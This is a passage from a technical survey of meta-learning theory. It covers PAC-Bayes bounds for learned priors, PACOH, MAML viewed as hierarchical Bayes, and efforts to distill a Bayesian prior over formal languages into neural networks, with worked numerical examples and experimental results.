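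A simplified version of their construction has 100 good tasks, ten million noisy ones and two examples of each. The learner has to find the correct label for one input, which is the same in every task. The good tasks show only this input, always with the correct label. In the noisy tasks, each example has a 10% chance of showing this input, and its label is then correct 50.001% of the time. If the learner could identify one good task, it would have the correct label. Otherwise, it can look for tasks that show the input twice with the same label. All 100 good tasks do this with the correct label, but so do about 25,000 noisy tasks, and another 25,000 do it with the wrong label. Chance differences between these two noisy groups are typically around 220, which can outweigh the 100 good tasks, so the learner gets the label wrong about a third of the time.

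A learner that knows the ranking can solve the problem by adding the datasets in order, from most to least useful. At each stage, it keeps only the classifiers whose error on the combined data is not clearly worse than the best, and at the end it picks one that it kept at every stage. An approximate ranking can also be enough. If β = 1, or if a fixed share of all the data comes from good tasks, the learner can pool all the data.

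Baxter's bounds concern the average error over tasks, so none of this contradicts them. In the simplified example, the wrong label makes the learner fail completely on a good task but raises the error on a noisy task by only 0.000002. Averaged over all tasks, the loss is about 0.00001, so a learner can fail completely on the good tasks and still satisfy Baxter's guarantee. Stein's theorem likewise guarantees a lower total error but not a better estimate for Clemente. Baxter also doesn't guarantee that more tasks can replace examples of the task itself, since *a* + *b*/*n* does not fall below *a* however large *n* becomes.

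The condition m < 2/β − 1 is restrictive. At β = 0.5 it allows only one or two examples per task, and Hanneke and Kpotufe suggested that more examples might let the learner recognise the good tasks. Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, prove that no fixed number of examples is enough for this. For every m, there are settings in which no learner without further knowledge can match the best rate available to an informed one, as long as the number of tasks is at least

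m^(mβ/(1 − β)).

At β = 0.5 this is mᵐ, which is ten billion tasks when each has ten examples and 10²⁰⁰ tasks when each has a hundred. So the theorem rules out a method that always works, but it has little bearing on realistically sized datasets with many examples per task.

The loss is also milder than in the earlier theorem, because an uninformed learner's error still falls as the number of tasks grows. Pooling all the data is nearly the best such a learner can do in this construction. Ignoring constants, with ten billion tasks of ten examples each, the error that an informed learner can guarantee in the worst case is about 13 times lower. On the construction's own tasks, a learner that knows which datasets are good does far better than this guarantee. In another example, one task is good and the many others have labels set by coin tosses. Pooling fails badly there, even if the good task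 is easy to recognise. Hanneke and Xu give an algorithm that succeeds in this example by ruling out, task by task, every classifier that the data clearly contradict. They leave open whether an uninformed learner could match an informed one if the number of tasks grew only polynomially with m.

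## A learned prior for neural networks, with a bound on its error

Baxter's covering-number bound grows with the size of the whole family of hypothesis spaces, so even for a small neural network it requires hundreds of millions of tasks. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") depend instead on how far the data move a learner away from its prior. David McAllester proved early bounds of this kind for single tasks in the late 1990s. Since 2014, researchers have extended them to priors learned from related tasks and used them to train neural networks.

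### A prior that need not express a belief

The learner fixes a distribution P over hypotheses before it sees any data. After m examples it chooses another distribution Q, and it makes each prediction with a hypothesis drawn at random from Q. If losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every possible Q satisfies

error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √[ (D(Q ‖ P) + ln(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1)) ].

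P and Q are usually called the "prior" and "posterior", but Q need not follow from Bayes' rule, and P need not express anyone's belief. The learner only has to choose P without looking at the data. The bound holds for every Q at once, so the learner may pick the Q that minimizes the right-hand side.

Take the toy problem with 256 labellings, and suppose the learner settles on one labelling that fits 100 examples without error. With a uniform prior, the divergence is ln 256 = 5.5 nats, and the bound on the error at 95% confidence is 0.26. With the hedged prior, which gives each of the six simple rules 15%, the bound is 0.22 if the labelling is one of those rules. If it is one of the other 250 labellings, the divergence rises to 7.8 nats and the bound to 0.28. An unsuitable prior therefore makes the bound larger but not false. (All three figures are very cautious. If the eight inputs are equally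 likely, 100 examples almost certainly include every one of them, and the true error is zero.)

The proof shows why a bad prior does no worse damage. For any function f of a hypothesis,

average of f under Q ≤ D(Q ‖ P) + ln(average of eᶠ under P).

Let f be a multiple of the gap between a hypothesis's true error and its training error. The logarithm on the right then involves P but not Q. Because the learner fixed P before seeing the data, the examples are a fresh sample for every hypothesis, and the logarithm is small with high probability. This step would fail if the learner chose P after seeing the data, because P could then favour hypotheses that fit by luck. P can otherwise be any distribution, whereas Aitchison's guarantee for the posterior predictive holds only if the tasks come from the learner's prior.

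### Treating the prior as random

If a prior lies close to good posteriors for many tasks, the penalty is small for each of them. The bound holds only if P is chosen without using the data the bound is applied to, so the learner cannot fit a prior to the training tasks and then apply the bound to those same tasks. *A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong Learning* (Pentina and Lampert, 2014) therefore treats the prior itself as a random variable. The learner fixes a hyperprior before it sees any tasks, chooses a hyperposterior afterwards, and draws a prior from the hyperposterior for each new task. The single-task argument then applies with priors in place of hypotheses and tasks in place of examples. The loss of a prior on a task is the error the learner reaches after training on that task with that prior, so its average over the environment is the transfer risk.

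Write D₀ for the divergence of the hyperposterior from the hyperprior, and Dᵢ for the average divergence of task i's posterior from a prior drawn from the hyperposterior. Apart from terms the learner can't influence, Pentina and Lampert's bound is

transfer risk ≤ average training error + (1/√n + 1/(n√m)) D₀ + (1/√m) × average of Dᵢ.

As in Baxter's theorem, more tasks cannot make up for too few examples of each, or the reverse.

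They applied the bound to linear predictors whose weights vary around a common centre. The learner estimates this centre by minimising the bound, then pulls each new task's weights towards it, much as the James–Stein estimator pulls batting averages towards the group mean. The method performed comparably to existing ones.

### The bound of Amit and Meir

Amit and Meir (2018), in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*, derived a tighter bound and made it usable for neural networks. They apply McAllester's theorem once to each training task and once to the environment, and divide the permitted failure probability δ among these n + 1 statements:

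transfer risk ≤ average training error
+ average over tasks of √[ (D₀ + Dᵢ + ln(2nm/δ)) / (2(m − 1)) ]
+ √[ (D₀ + ln(2n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) ].

The training error is the learner's error on the n tasks it has seen, using priors from the hyperposterior. The within-task penalty, on the second line, accounts for the risk that a posterior fits its m examples by luck, and it shrinks as m grows. The environment penalty, on the third line, accounts for the risk that the n tasks are unrepresentative. It shrinks only as n grows, however many examples each task has.

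Even in the best case, where D₀ = 0, the environment penalty is large. At 95% confidence, it is 0.81 for five tasks, 0.58 for ten and 0.20 for a hundred, and it falls to 0.10 only at about 500 tasks. A digit classifier that guesses at random has an error of 0.9, so with five tasks and any realistic within-task penalty, the bound is almost uninformative.

A D₀ of 0 would mean that the learner had not used its training tasks. In one of Amit and Meir's experiments, the prior had about 44,000 parameters, a mean and a log-variance for each of some 22,000 weights. They gave every parameter a standard deviation of 2,000 under the hyperprior and 0.001 under the hyperposterior. The divergence between two normal distributions with these standard deviations is at least 14 nats per parameter, or about 600,000 nats for the whole prior, which makes the environment penalty for five tasks more than 250.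 The formula they print counts the 14 nats only once, but even then the penalty is about 1.5. Both values exceed 1, the largest possible error, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these networks.

Amit and Meir use the bound as a training objective, though, so its value matters less. Whether minimising it leads to a good prior depends on how it weighs training error against divergence. Adding 5 to the bound would make it useless as a guarantee but wouldn't change which prior minimises it. But then the theorem is no longer the reason to trust the result, and the method has to be tested on new tasks.

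### Permuted labels and permuted pixels

In Amit and Meir's networks, every weight has a normal prior with its own mean μ and variance σ², and every task has a normal posterior of the same form. Moving a weight's posterior mean to μᵢ adds

(μᵢ − μ)² / (2σ²)

to the divergence. A small prior variance therefore holds the weight nearly in place, while a large one leaves it free to adapt. In the training phase, gradient descent adjusts the prior and all n posteriors together. For a new task, the prior stays fixed, and only the new posterior changes, starting from the prior.

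They built two environments from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In one, each task shuffles the ten labels, so every 3 might be labeled a 7. In the other, each task swaps 200 randomly chosen pairs of pixels. The learner trained on five tasks with permuted labels or ten with permuted pixels, each with 60,000 examples. It then received 2,000 examples of each new task. The table gives the average error on 20 new tasks.

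| Method | Permuted labels | Permuted pixels |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, ordinary network | 2.82% | 7.65% |
| From scratch, random weights without a prior penalty | 2.27% | 7.92% |
| Starting from the weights of one training task | 1.07% | 7.95% |
| The same, with suitable layers frozen by hand | 0.69% | 6.57% |
| Learned prior, McAllester's bound | 0.91% | 3.40% |
| Learned prior, a bound by Matthias Seeger | 0.75% | 3.54% |
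| Variational hierarchical Bayes | 0.85% | 3.52% |
| MAML | 1.16% | 3.77% |
| Learned prior, bound of 2014 | 82.8% | 74.9% |

The learned prior cut the error by more than half in both environments. On permuted pixels, it also had a much lower error than the version with hand-picked frozen layers, which took its weights from a single training task. MAML, which learns initial weights that a few gradient steps can adapt to a new task, came close to the learned prior. MAML's 95% interval on permuted pixels was ± 0.8 points, so the difference there could be due to chance. MAML also suits tasks with far fewer than 2,000 examples.

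The last line of the table shows the effect of weighting the divergence too heavily. With 60,000 examples per task, the 2014 bound adds 1/√m, or 0.004, to the objective for every nat of divergence within a task. The variational version, which approximates the posterior of a hierarchical Bayesian model by normal distributions, adds 1/m, or 0.000017. Amit and Meir's bound puts the divergences under a square root, so each further nat adds less than the last. When the divergences total 1,000 nats, one more adds about 0.00005. A network has to move thousands of weights to learn a task, and under the 2014 objective the penalty for doing so outweighed the reduction in error.

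The variational version has no bound on the transfer risk, yet it did about as well as the two successful bounds. The experiments are therefore good evidence for balancing fit against distance from a shared prior, but they give little reason to do so with a PAC-Bayes bound rather than approximate hierarchical Bayes.

### Too few tasks, and what the prior left free

On permuted labels, a prior learned from only one or two training tasks caused negative transfer, meaning that the error on new tasks was higher than the 2.27% from learning from scratch. The prior helped with three or more training tasks. On permuted pixels, more swaps made the tasks differ more from one another, so the prior needed more training tasks before it helped.

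A likely explanation is that a single task doesn't show what varies between tasks. A prior suited to that task alone would restrict the output layer to one order of labels. The hyperprior could have discouraged this, but its standard deviation of 2,000 was so large that it hardly favoured any prior over another. The bound gives no guarantee in this case, because the environment penalty is infinite for one task, compared with 1.5 for two.

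With enough tasks, the prior adapted to each environment. On permuted labels, it gave the weights of the lower layers small variances and those of the output layer large ones, so a network learning a new task could keep the image features and relearn the labels. On permuted pixels, it nearly fixed the weights from the last hidden layer to the output and left the earlier layers free to adapt to the new arrangement of pixels.

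Baxter's network with shared features fixed in advance which weights the tasks shared, whereas Amit and Meir's method learned this from the tasks.

### A closed formula for the hyperposterior

Amit and Meir's method has to store and adjust a separate posterior for every training task, which becomes impractical at around 50 tasks. Rothfuss, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *PACOH*, removed these posteriors from the problem. (The name stands for "PAC-optimal hyper-posterior".) Their bound has the form

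transfer risk ≤ average training error + (1/β) × average of Dᵢ + (1/λ + 1/(nβ)) D₀ + C,

where β and λ are positive numbers chosen in advance and C does not depend on the priors or posteriors. The derivation uses one fact twice. Among all distributions Q, the one that minimises the average of a loss g plus D(Q ‖ P)/β is

Q(h) ∝ P(h) e^(−βg(h)),

and the minimum is −(1/β) ln Z, where Z is the average of e^(−βg) under P.

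1. Apply this to each training task, with g as the training error. For a given prior P, the best posterior reduces the task's training error plus Dᵢ/β to −(1/β) ln Zᵢ(P).
2. Put this into the bound. The task posteriors disappear, and only the hyperposterior remains to be chosen.
3. The bound is now again an average loss plus a multiple of a divergence, with priors in place of hypotheses. The same fact gives the best hyperposterior:

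hyperposterior(P) ∝ hyperprior(P) × [Z₁(P) ⋯ Zₙ(P)]^(λ/(nβ + λ)).

If the loss is the negative log-probability of an example and β = m, the best posterior in step 1 is the ordinary Bayesian one, and Zᵢ(P) is the probability of task i's data under the prior P. The formula then gives the hyperposterior of hierarchical Bayes, except that the likelihood is raised to an exponent smaller than 1, which is known as tempering. With the common choice λ = n, the exponent is 1/(m + 1), so a whole task counts roughly as much as one average example.

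Suppose the biologist has three insects from each of 20 species, knows the spreads within and between species, and has an almost flat hyperprior for the centre of the species means. Under hierarchical Bayes, the posterior for the centre then has a standard deviation of 0.72 cm. PACOH raises the likelihood to the power 1/4, which doubles the standard deviation to 1.44 cm.

If the model is right, this caution wastes information, because exact hierarchical Bayes already has the lowest expected loss. The bound, on the other hand, does not need the model to be right. As λ grows without limit, the exponent approaches 1 and PACOH turns into hierarchical Bayes, but C then grows without limit too. For losses between 0 and 1,

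C = λ/(8n) + β/(8m) + ln(1/δ)/√n.

So this theorem gives no guarantee for exact hierarchical Bayes. With λ = n and β = m, C never falls below 0.25. With λ = √n and β = √m, C shrinks to zero as the data grow, but its last part alone is 1.34 for five tasks at 95% confidence, so the bound still guarantees nothing with a handful of tasks. Rothfuss and colleagues describe their bound as much tighter than Amit and Meir's in most practical cases, mainly because D₀ no longer counts separately for every task.

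### PACOH with few training tasks

Rothfuss and colleagues represent the hyperposterior by several priors. An algorithm moves these priors towards regions of high probability while keeping them apart from each other. They tested this method with Bayesian neural networks and Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions, defined by a mean function and a kernel that specifies how strongly the outputs at any two inputs are correlated. For Gaussian processes, Zᵢ has an exact formula.

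The table gives the prediction error in three environments, whose tasks are calibration sessions of a Swiss X-ray laser, coma scores of intensive-care patients, and temperature sensors in a building. It gives the accuracy in a fourth, whose tasks are alphabets from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. In Omniglot, the learner had 30 training tasks and had to tell five letters apart after seeing five examples of each.

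| Method | Laser | Coma score | Temperature | Omniglot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, no transfer | 0.876 | 2.240 | 0.276 | – |
| Gaussian process, empirical Bayes | 0.974 | 1.654 | 0.058 | – |
| Gaussian process, PACOH | 0.376 | 1.498 | 0.065 | – |
| Bayesian network, no transfer | 0.529 | 2.664 | 0.109 | 79.5% |
| Bayesian network, Amit and Meir | 0.486 | 2.009 | 0.050 | 70.0% |
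| MAML | 0.730 | 1.895 | 0.045 | 69.3% |
| Bayesian network, PACOH | 0.372 | 1.561 | 0.043 | 88.5% |

On Omniglot, Amit and Meir's method and MAML both did about ten points worse than a network that learned each task alone, so negative transfer can also happen with 30 tasks. PACOH did nine points better than that network, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of nine points across five runs, far more than the other methods' did. On the temperature sensors, PACOH was barely ahead of MAML.

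The Gaussian process experiments compare averaging over priors with picking one. The empirical Bayes version picks the prior that maximises the product of the same Zᵢ, without a hyperprior. On the laser data, it did no better than learning from scratch, while PACOH's error was less than half as large. In two synthetic environments, the prior chosen by empirical Bayes worked much better on its training tasks than on new ones, which Rothfuss and colleagues call meta-overfitting. The gap was large with fewer than 100 tasks and shrank as their number grew, while PACOH showed hardly any gap. Rothfuss and colleagues credit the hyperprior, which penalises complicated priors. But PACOH also averages over several priors, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

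In the last test, the learner searched for peptides that bind strongly to an immune-system protein, a step in designing vaccines. Each genetic variant of the protein was a task. The learner acquired a prior from five variants, then searched among more than 800 candidate peptides for a sixth, the one genetically least like the others. It came close to the best candidate within ten trials, while searches with standard priors were still clearly behind after 50.

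PACOH assumes, like Baxter, that training tasks and new tasks come from the same environment. Zhang, Jose and Simeone (2021), in *Transfer Bayesian Meta-Learning via Weighted Free Energy Minimization*, consider a learner that has many training tasks from one environment but only a few from the environment the new tasks will come from, such as a medical classifier trained mostly on data from a cancer hospital. They weight the two groups separately in PACOH's formula. In an experiment on wave-shaped functions, training on 15 tasks from each environment gave better predictions than training on the 15 relevant tasks alone, and nearly as good as training on 30 relevant tasks. However, each group's weight equalled its share of the tasks, which amounts to pooling the two groups, so the experiment shows that somewhat different tasks can help but does not test the weighting.

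### Learning the learning algorithm

Amit and Meir's method uses the prior mean both as the starting point for training on a new task and as the point towards which the penalty pulls the weights. Zakerinia, Behjati and Lampert (2024), in *More Flexible PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning by Learning Learning Algorithms*, saw no reason why one point should be best for both. Their bound covers a learner that chooses a distribution over learning algorithms, which may differ in their initial weights, features or optimisation method as well as in their priors.

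They repeated the MNIST experiments with much less data, using ten training tasks of 600 examples each and 100 examples of each new task. On permuted labels, learning from scratch had an error of 19.6%, Amit and Meir's method 13.7%, and the version with separate starting point and penalty 7.9%. On permuted pixels, both methods had an error of 9.9%, compared with 28.9% from scratch, and the separate version learned almost the same point for the start and the penalty.

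The rerun also included an objective from *A General framework for PAC-Bayes Bounds for Meta-Learning* (2022), which derives several kinds of bound from a common argument. With this objective, the error was 11.2% on permuted pixels but 90.1% on permuted labels, which is no better than guessing. So a valid bound can be useless as an objective in one environment even if it works well in another.

Newer bounds give tighter guarantees. Zakerinia and colleagues compared their bounds with earlier ones on linear classifiers with two inputs and five examples per task. Theirs fell below 1 with ten training tasks, while the earlier bounds were still above 1 with fewer than 20. This is partly because their within-task penalty divides the complexity term for learning a prior by the total number of examples, nm, whereas Amit and Meir divide it by m, the number per task. But the environment penalty remains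 large when there are few tasks. With zero divergence and 95% confidence, it is 0.72 for five tasks, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 370. The comparison also used classifiers with only two weights, which are much simpler than neural networks.

### System identification and distributed search

Two papers from 2026 use learned priors in engineering problems where each task has little data. In *PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems*, Huang and Michailidis (2026) estimate how a system such as an aircraft changes from one moment to the next. The system's state is a list of d numbers. Multiplying it by a d × d matrix A and adding noise gives the next state. Each system is a task with its own A, and the learner uses the training systems to fit a normal prior over these matrices.

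Successive states depend on one another, so the usual PAC-Bayes proof does not apply. Huang and Michailidis prove a version for dependent data and use it to motivate their objective, the average loss plus the divergence per time step. They say that the objective is not the bound itself. Because they use the exact Bayesian posterior for each system, the objective becomes the negative log-probability of the data under the prior, for the same reason that PACOH's formula holds. Apart from two terms that keep the prior well behaved, this is empirical Bayes, as with the batting averages. Their theory also does not establish how well a prior learned from a limited number of systems suits new ones.

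They tested the method on simulated systems, with 100 training systems and trajectories of 25 steps. For stable systems with 50 state variables, where A has 2,500 unknown entries, the learned prior gave a squared error in A of 0.21, compared with 0.84 from estimating each system separately and 0.67 from pulling each estimate towards the average training matrix. The test favoured the method, because the simulation drew its matrices from the same family of priors that the learner assumed. The error in forecasts five steps ahead barely fell, from 0.0258 to 0.0257.

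A prior can give accurate parameter estimates and still give very poor forecasts. For unstable systems with ten variables, pulling towards the average matrix gave a much smaller error in A than the learned prior did, 0.007 against 0.139. But its forecast error was about 22,000, compared with 58 for the learned prior, because small errors in the directions in which the system grows multiply at every step.

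Rane, Yamana and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Collaborative and Distributed Bayesian Optimization*, apply PACOH to Bayesian optimisation, which uses a probabilistic model of an expensive process to choose the next setting to try. They consider factories that tune similar processes but will not share their data. In PACOH, the logarithm of the hyperposterior is a sum with one term per task, so each factory can compute the gradient of its own term and send only that gradient to a coordinator. The result is the same as if all the data were in one place.

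They simulated five factories with 100 trials each. On the hardest of four test problems, a standard function with six inputs, the remaining distance from the optimum on a normalised scale was 0.58 for factories working alone and 0.03 with the learned prior. On the other three, factories working alone already came within 0.02 of the optimum. The score is measured on the same five tasks used to learn the prior, so this is multi-task learning and does not involve the guarantee for new tasks.

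An eavesdropper could reconstruct which settings a factory had tried from the gradients, and the reconstruction improved as the search approached the optimum. Adding random noise to the gradients prevented this but made the search somewhat worse.

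## A prior over languages, transferred to a neural network

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) learns only a network's starting weights, not an explicit prior, but on permuted digits it performed nearly as well as Amit and Meir's learned prior. In simple models, starting from those weights has the same effect as using a Gaussian prior centred on them. Two cognitive scientists have used MAML to give a network a prior over languages that they specified in advance, but other researchers dispute that the network acquired that prior.

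### Learning where to start

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, designed MAML to work with any model that learns by gradient descent. Call the shared starting weights π and the adapted weights for task i θᵢ. The algorithm has one loop inside another:

1. The inner loop copies π for each task in a batch and takes one or a few gradient steps on m examples of that task. With a single step of size α, θᵢ = π − α × (gradient of the loss at π).
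2. The outer loop computes the loss of each θᵢ on fresh examples of its task, and changes π to reduce the total: π ← π − β × (gradient of the total loss with respect to π).

The outer gradient measures how a change in π would affect the loss after adaptation, so the algorithm has to differentiate through the inner steps. Ordinary pretraining instead trains the weights to do well on all the tasks before any adaptation.

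In the insect example, suppose the only weight is the predicted length, which starts at 10 cm. If the loss is half the squared error, averaged over the specimens, each step with α = 0.5 moves the prediction halfway to the sample average. The specimens of 16, 12 and 15 cm average 14.33 cm, so three steps move the prediction to 12.17, 13.25 and then 13.79 cm.

Suppose a fourth specimen measures 15 cm, which is 1.21 cm more than predicted. Each inner step halves the influence of the start, so starting 1 cm higher would have raised the final prediction by 0.125 cm. The outer loop therefore moves the start by β × 1.21 × 0.125, which for β = 1 takes it from 10 to 10.15 cm. With many species and small outer steps, the start settles near the average of the species means, which is also where empirical Bayes would centre its prior.

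### Why a starting point acts as a prior

After k inner steps, the prediction is

x̄ + (1 − α)ᵏ (π − x̄),

where x̄ is the sample average. The posterior mean for the batting averages had the same form, with B in place of (1 − α)ᵏ. So stopping after k steps gives exactly the Bayesian estimate for some normal prior centred on π. If v is the variance of the sample average (here 4/3), the variance of that prior is

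t² = v [(1 − α)⁻ᵏ − 1].

| Inner steps | Prediction (cm) | Standard deviation of the equivalent prior (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.17 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 13.25 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 13.79 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 14.20 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 14.33 | 37 |

The true standard deviation between species is 3 cm, which gives a Bayesian estimate of 13.77 cm. Three steps happen to come very close to that estimate. After one step the starting point still has too much influence, and after ten it has almost none.

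In *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018) use a 1996 result by Reginaldo Santos to show that this holds for linear regression with any number of weights. The equivalent prior is a Gaussian centred on the initial weights, and its covariance depends on the step size, the number of steps and the inputs.

The outer loop then corresponds to empirical Bayes, which scores each π by the probability of the data, averaged over every possible θᵢ. Grant and colleagues replace this average with the probability of the fresh examples at the single value of θᵢ that the inner loop reached. The negative logarithm of that probability is the loss that MAML's outer loop minimises. For the insects, this shortcut does not harm the choice of π, because the uncertainty it leaves out is the same for every start.

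Basic MAML learns only the centre of the prior. The user sets the spread by choosing the step size and the number of steps, usually without thinking of it that way. Finn and colleagues mention that the algorithm could also learn the step size.

Even in the linear case, the equivalent prior is odd because it changes with the amount of data. If the biologist has only the 16 cm specimen, three steps give an estimate of 15.25 cm, whereas the Bayesian estimate is 14.2 cm. The equivalent prior now has a standard deviation of 5.3 cm instead of 3.1 cm, although the species haven't become more varied.

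For deep networks the equivalence is much weaker. The loss is no longer a quadratic function of the weights, so the point where gradient descent stops need not be the most probable one under any Gaussian prior centered on the starting weights. Grant and colleagues still interpret that point as the peak of an implicit posterior, but there is no general formula for the corresponding prior. Using a single point also discards the uncertainty about θᵢ, which in a deep network may depend on the starting weights.

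They tried to restore some of this uncertainty by putting a Gaussian around each adapted point. In a standard image test, the network is given one labelled picture from each of five new classes and then classifies further pictures. MAML got 48.7% right and the modified version 49.4%, with 95% intervals of about ± 1.8 points, so the difference may be due to chance. Fine-tuning without meta-learning reached only 28.9%. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (Rochussen and Fortuin, 2026) takes a more direct approach, learning an explicit prior over a network's weights from a collection of datasets.

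### A prior that favours short rules

A formal language is a set of strings defined by an exact rule. One example is the set AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on, where each string is a run of As followed by the same number of Bs. Yang and Piantadosi (2022), in *One model for the learning of language*, built a Bayesian learner that infers such rules from a few strings, using a prior that favours short rules.

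Suppose the learner has seen A, AA and AAA once each. Under the rule "one or more As", with a 50% chance of stopping after each A, these strings have a probability of 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64. Under a rule that lists exactly these three strings as equally likely, the probability is 1/27. The strings are 2.4 times as probable under the list, so the learner will expect AAAA only if its prior favours the shorter rule by more than that factor.

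Searching through possible rules is slow, and the Bayesian learner can't handle a realistic amount of English. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, whose article appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025, tried to transfer a prior of this kind to a network. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They wrote a program that generates random languages from a few building blocks, such as joining two parts, choosing between alternatives and repeating a part. One building block keeps separate parts of a string in step, for instance by making the second half a copy of the first. Languages that need fewer building blocks are more probable.
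2. They sampled 25,000 languages from this program for training and 500 for validation, each with at most ten symbols.
3. They applied MAML to an LSTM, a network that reads a string one symbol at a time and predicts the next. In each round, a copy of the network trained on between 1 and 20 batches of ten strings from one language. The outer loop then adjusted the original network according to the copy's errors on 1,000 further strings.

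Each language is a task, and the program that generates the languages is the environment. The researchers know this environment exactly and can draw as many tasks from it as they like, whereas Efron and Morris had to estimate theirs from 18 players.

The program does not use Yang and Piantadosi's prior because, when McCoy and Griffiths sampled 10,000 languages from it, 94.4% contained only a single string. Training a network on enough interesting languages would have taken an impractical number of samples. The Bayesian learner did worse when they gave it their own building blocks, so the two learners in the comparison that follows have different priors. Similar scores can show that the network learns about as well as the Bayesian learner, but not that it has the same prior.

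### New languages from a few strings

McCoy and Griffiths tested the network on the 56 formal languages that Yang and Piantadosi used, none of which appeared in the meta-training. The network's F-score on a language combines the proportion of the network's 25 most probable strings that belong to the language with the proportion of the language's 25 most probable strings that the network produces.

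The meta-trained network scored close to the Bayesian learner on average over the 56 languages. An ordinary network with the same architecture needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian learner to reach a given score. Pretraining on all 25,000 languages as one large dataset worked much worse than MAML, so the benefit did not come only from seeing similar strings. The method worked less well with transformers, the architecture behind current language models, than with LSTMs.

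The network's main advantage over explicit Bayesian inference is speed. The Bayesian learner took between one minute and seven days to learn a language, while the network took between 10 milliseconds and two and a half minutes. Meta-training takes additional time, but the researchers do it only once.

### English addressed to children

This speed let McCoy and Griffiths try the same starting weights on 8.5 million words that English-speaking parents had said to their children. English has far more symbols than the formal languages (17,096 words instead of ten), so they replaced the network's first and last layers with randomly initialized ones and kept the rest. They tuned the training settings separately for the ordinary and the meta-trained network.

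The table gives the perplexity on new text. A perplexity of 20 means that the network is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

| Training text | Hidden units per layer | Ordinary network | Meta-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 8.5 million words | 1,024 | 19.75 | 19.67 |
| Half | 1,024 | 23.4 | 22.7 |
| One thirty-second (about 270,000 words) | 64 | 57.4 | 51.2 |

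The last row shows the largest improvement McCoy and Griffiths found for any combination of network size and amount of text. On the full corpus the difference is statistically clear but only 0.4%, roughly what one would expect, since a prior matters less with so much data. But the benefit was also small for large networks trained on very little text. They suspect that a large network needs a certain amount of English before it can use weights tuned to ten-symbol languages.

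They also tested grammar with pairs of sentences such as "The book on the chair is blue" and "The book was on the chair is blue". A network should give the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The meta-trained network did slightly better than the ordinary one on all four collections of such pairs. On two of them, most of the advantage came from sentences with repeated structures, like "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen". Without these, the two networks scored 73.3% and 73.2% on the collection with plausible sentences. The meta-trained network also made more use of repetition. Its perplexity on a sentence fell further than the ordinary network's when the same sentence had come just before. Both effects are consistent with the building blocks for repeating and copying.

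In a 2025 comment, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers answers no for English. The perplexities give this view some support. The meta-trained network learned formal languages from about a tenth of the data, but there was no comparable reduction for English. When trained on half of the English text, it still had clearly worse perplexity than the ordinary network trained on all of it.

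### Which bias the network acquired

McCoy and Griffiths see control over the bias as another advantage of the method. A 21-kilobyte program generates their whole environment, and anyone who wants a network with a different bias can edit the program and repeat the training. This works as intended only if the network acquires the prior that the program expresses.

Even when MAML does estimate a prior, it is a prior over weights, centred on initial weights that suit the particular architecture. This prior implies a distribution over languages, but the theory doesn't guarantee that the distribution resembles the one that generated the training languages. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, tested whether it does.

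The experiment used 5,000 generated formal languages, whose shortest descriptions were spread evenly in length from 0 to 100 bits. Some networks were meta-trained mostly on the simple languages and others mostly on the complex ones. If a network acquires the prior of the languages it is meta-trained on, the networks trained mostly on complex languages should be biased towards complicated rules and generalise badly from a few strings. Both groups did much better than networks without meta-training and did not differ significantly from each other.

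In a second experiment, the networks were meta-trained on a single language, with its symbols reassigned at random in every round. A Bayesian learner whose prior puts all its probability on one language could never learn another. But networks that had practised only on AⁿBⁿCⁿ (equal numbers of As, Bs and Cs in that order) learned the other test languages at least as well as networks that had practised on all 5,000. So did networks that had practised only on another language that requires some form of memory, such as counting. Practice on a language with a simpler rule, such as "any number of As", hardly helped.

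Goodale and colleagues conclude that meta-training gives the network useful mechanisms, especially counters, rather than a preference for simplicity. When they repeated the experiment with GRUs, a related type of network that earlier work had found unable to count arbitrarily high, meta-training did not help.

The evidence against the simplicity prior is fairly strong, but the evidence for counters is indirect, because the study did not include a search for counters inside the networks. Its "complex" environment also stopped at 100 bits, so it favoured moderately complex languages at most. A ready-made counter is also an inductive bias, since it makes the network prefer hypotheses that involve counting. In Baxter's terms, it would be a feature that many tasks share. So the network learned a bias from its tasks, but apparently one that differs from the prior in the program.

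### Training for longer, and on longer strings

Tarshish and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*. A Bayesian learner weighs the prior against the data whenever it evaluates a hypothesis, but the meta-trained network minimises only its prediction error on the new strings, an objective that does not include the prior.

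They support the objection with an experiment on one of McCoy and Griffiths's 40 published networks. A Bayesian learner would not get worse by computing for longer, but this network did when it was trained for longer. The original tests had stopped after 6 passes through the data when there were ten strings and 15 when there were a hundred. When Well and colleagues continued to 55, the error on the training strings kept falling but the error on new strings rose, most clearly for languages with a large variety of strings.

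The same happens with the insects, where ten steps erase nearly all influence of the starting point. Grant and colleagues interpret the prior as the starting weights together with the number of steps, so running the network longer amounts to replacing the prior with a flatter one. The experiment therefore doesn't refute their interpretation. Well and colleagues also doubt that a fixed number of steps could balance fit to the data against closeness to the starting point. It does so exactly in a linear model, but there is no such result for an LSTM. Someone still has to choose the number of steps, and the tests departed from the meta-training procedure by going through the same strings several times and finishing with a different optimiser.

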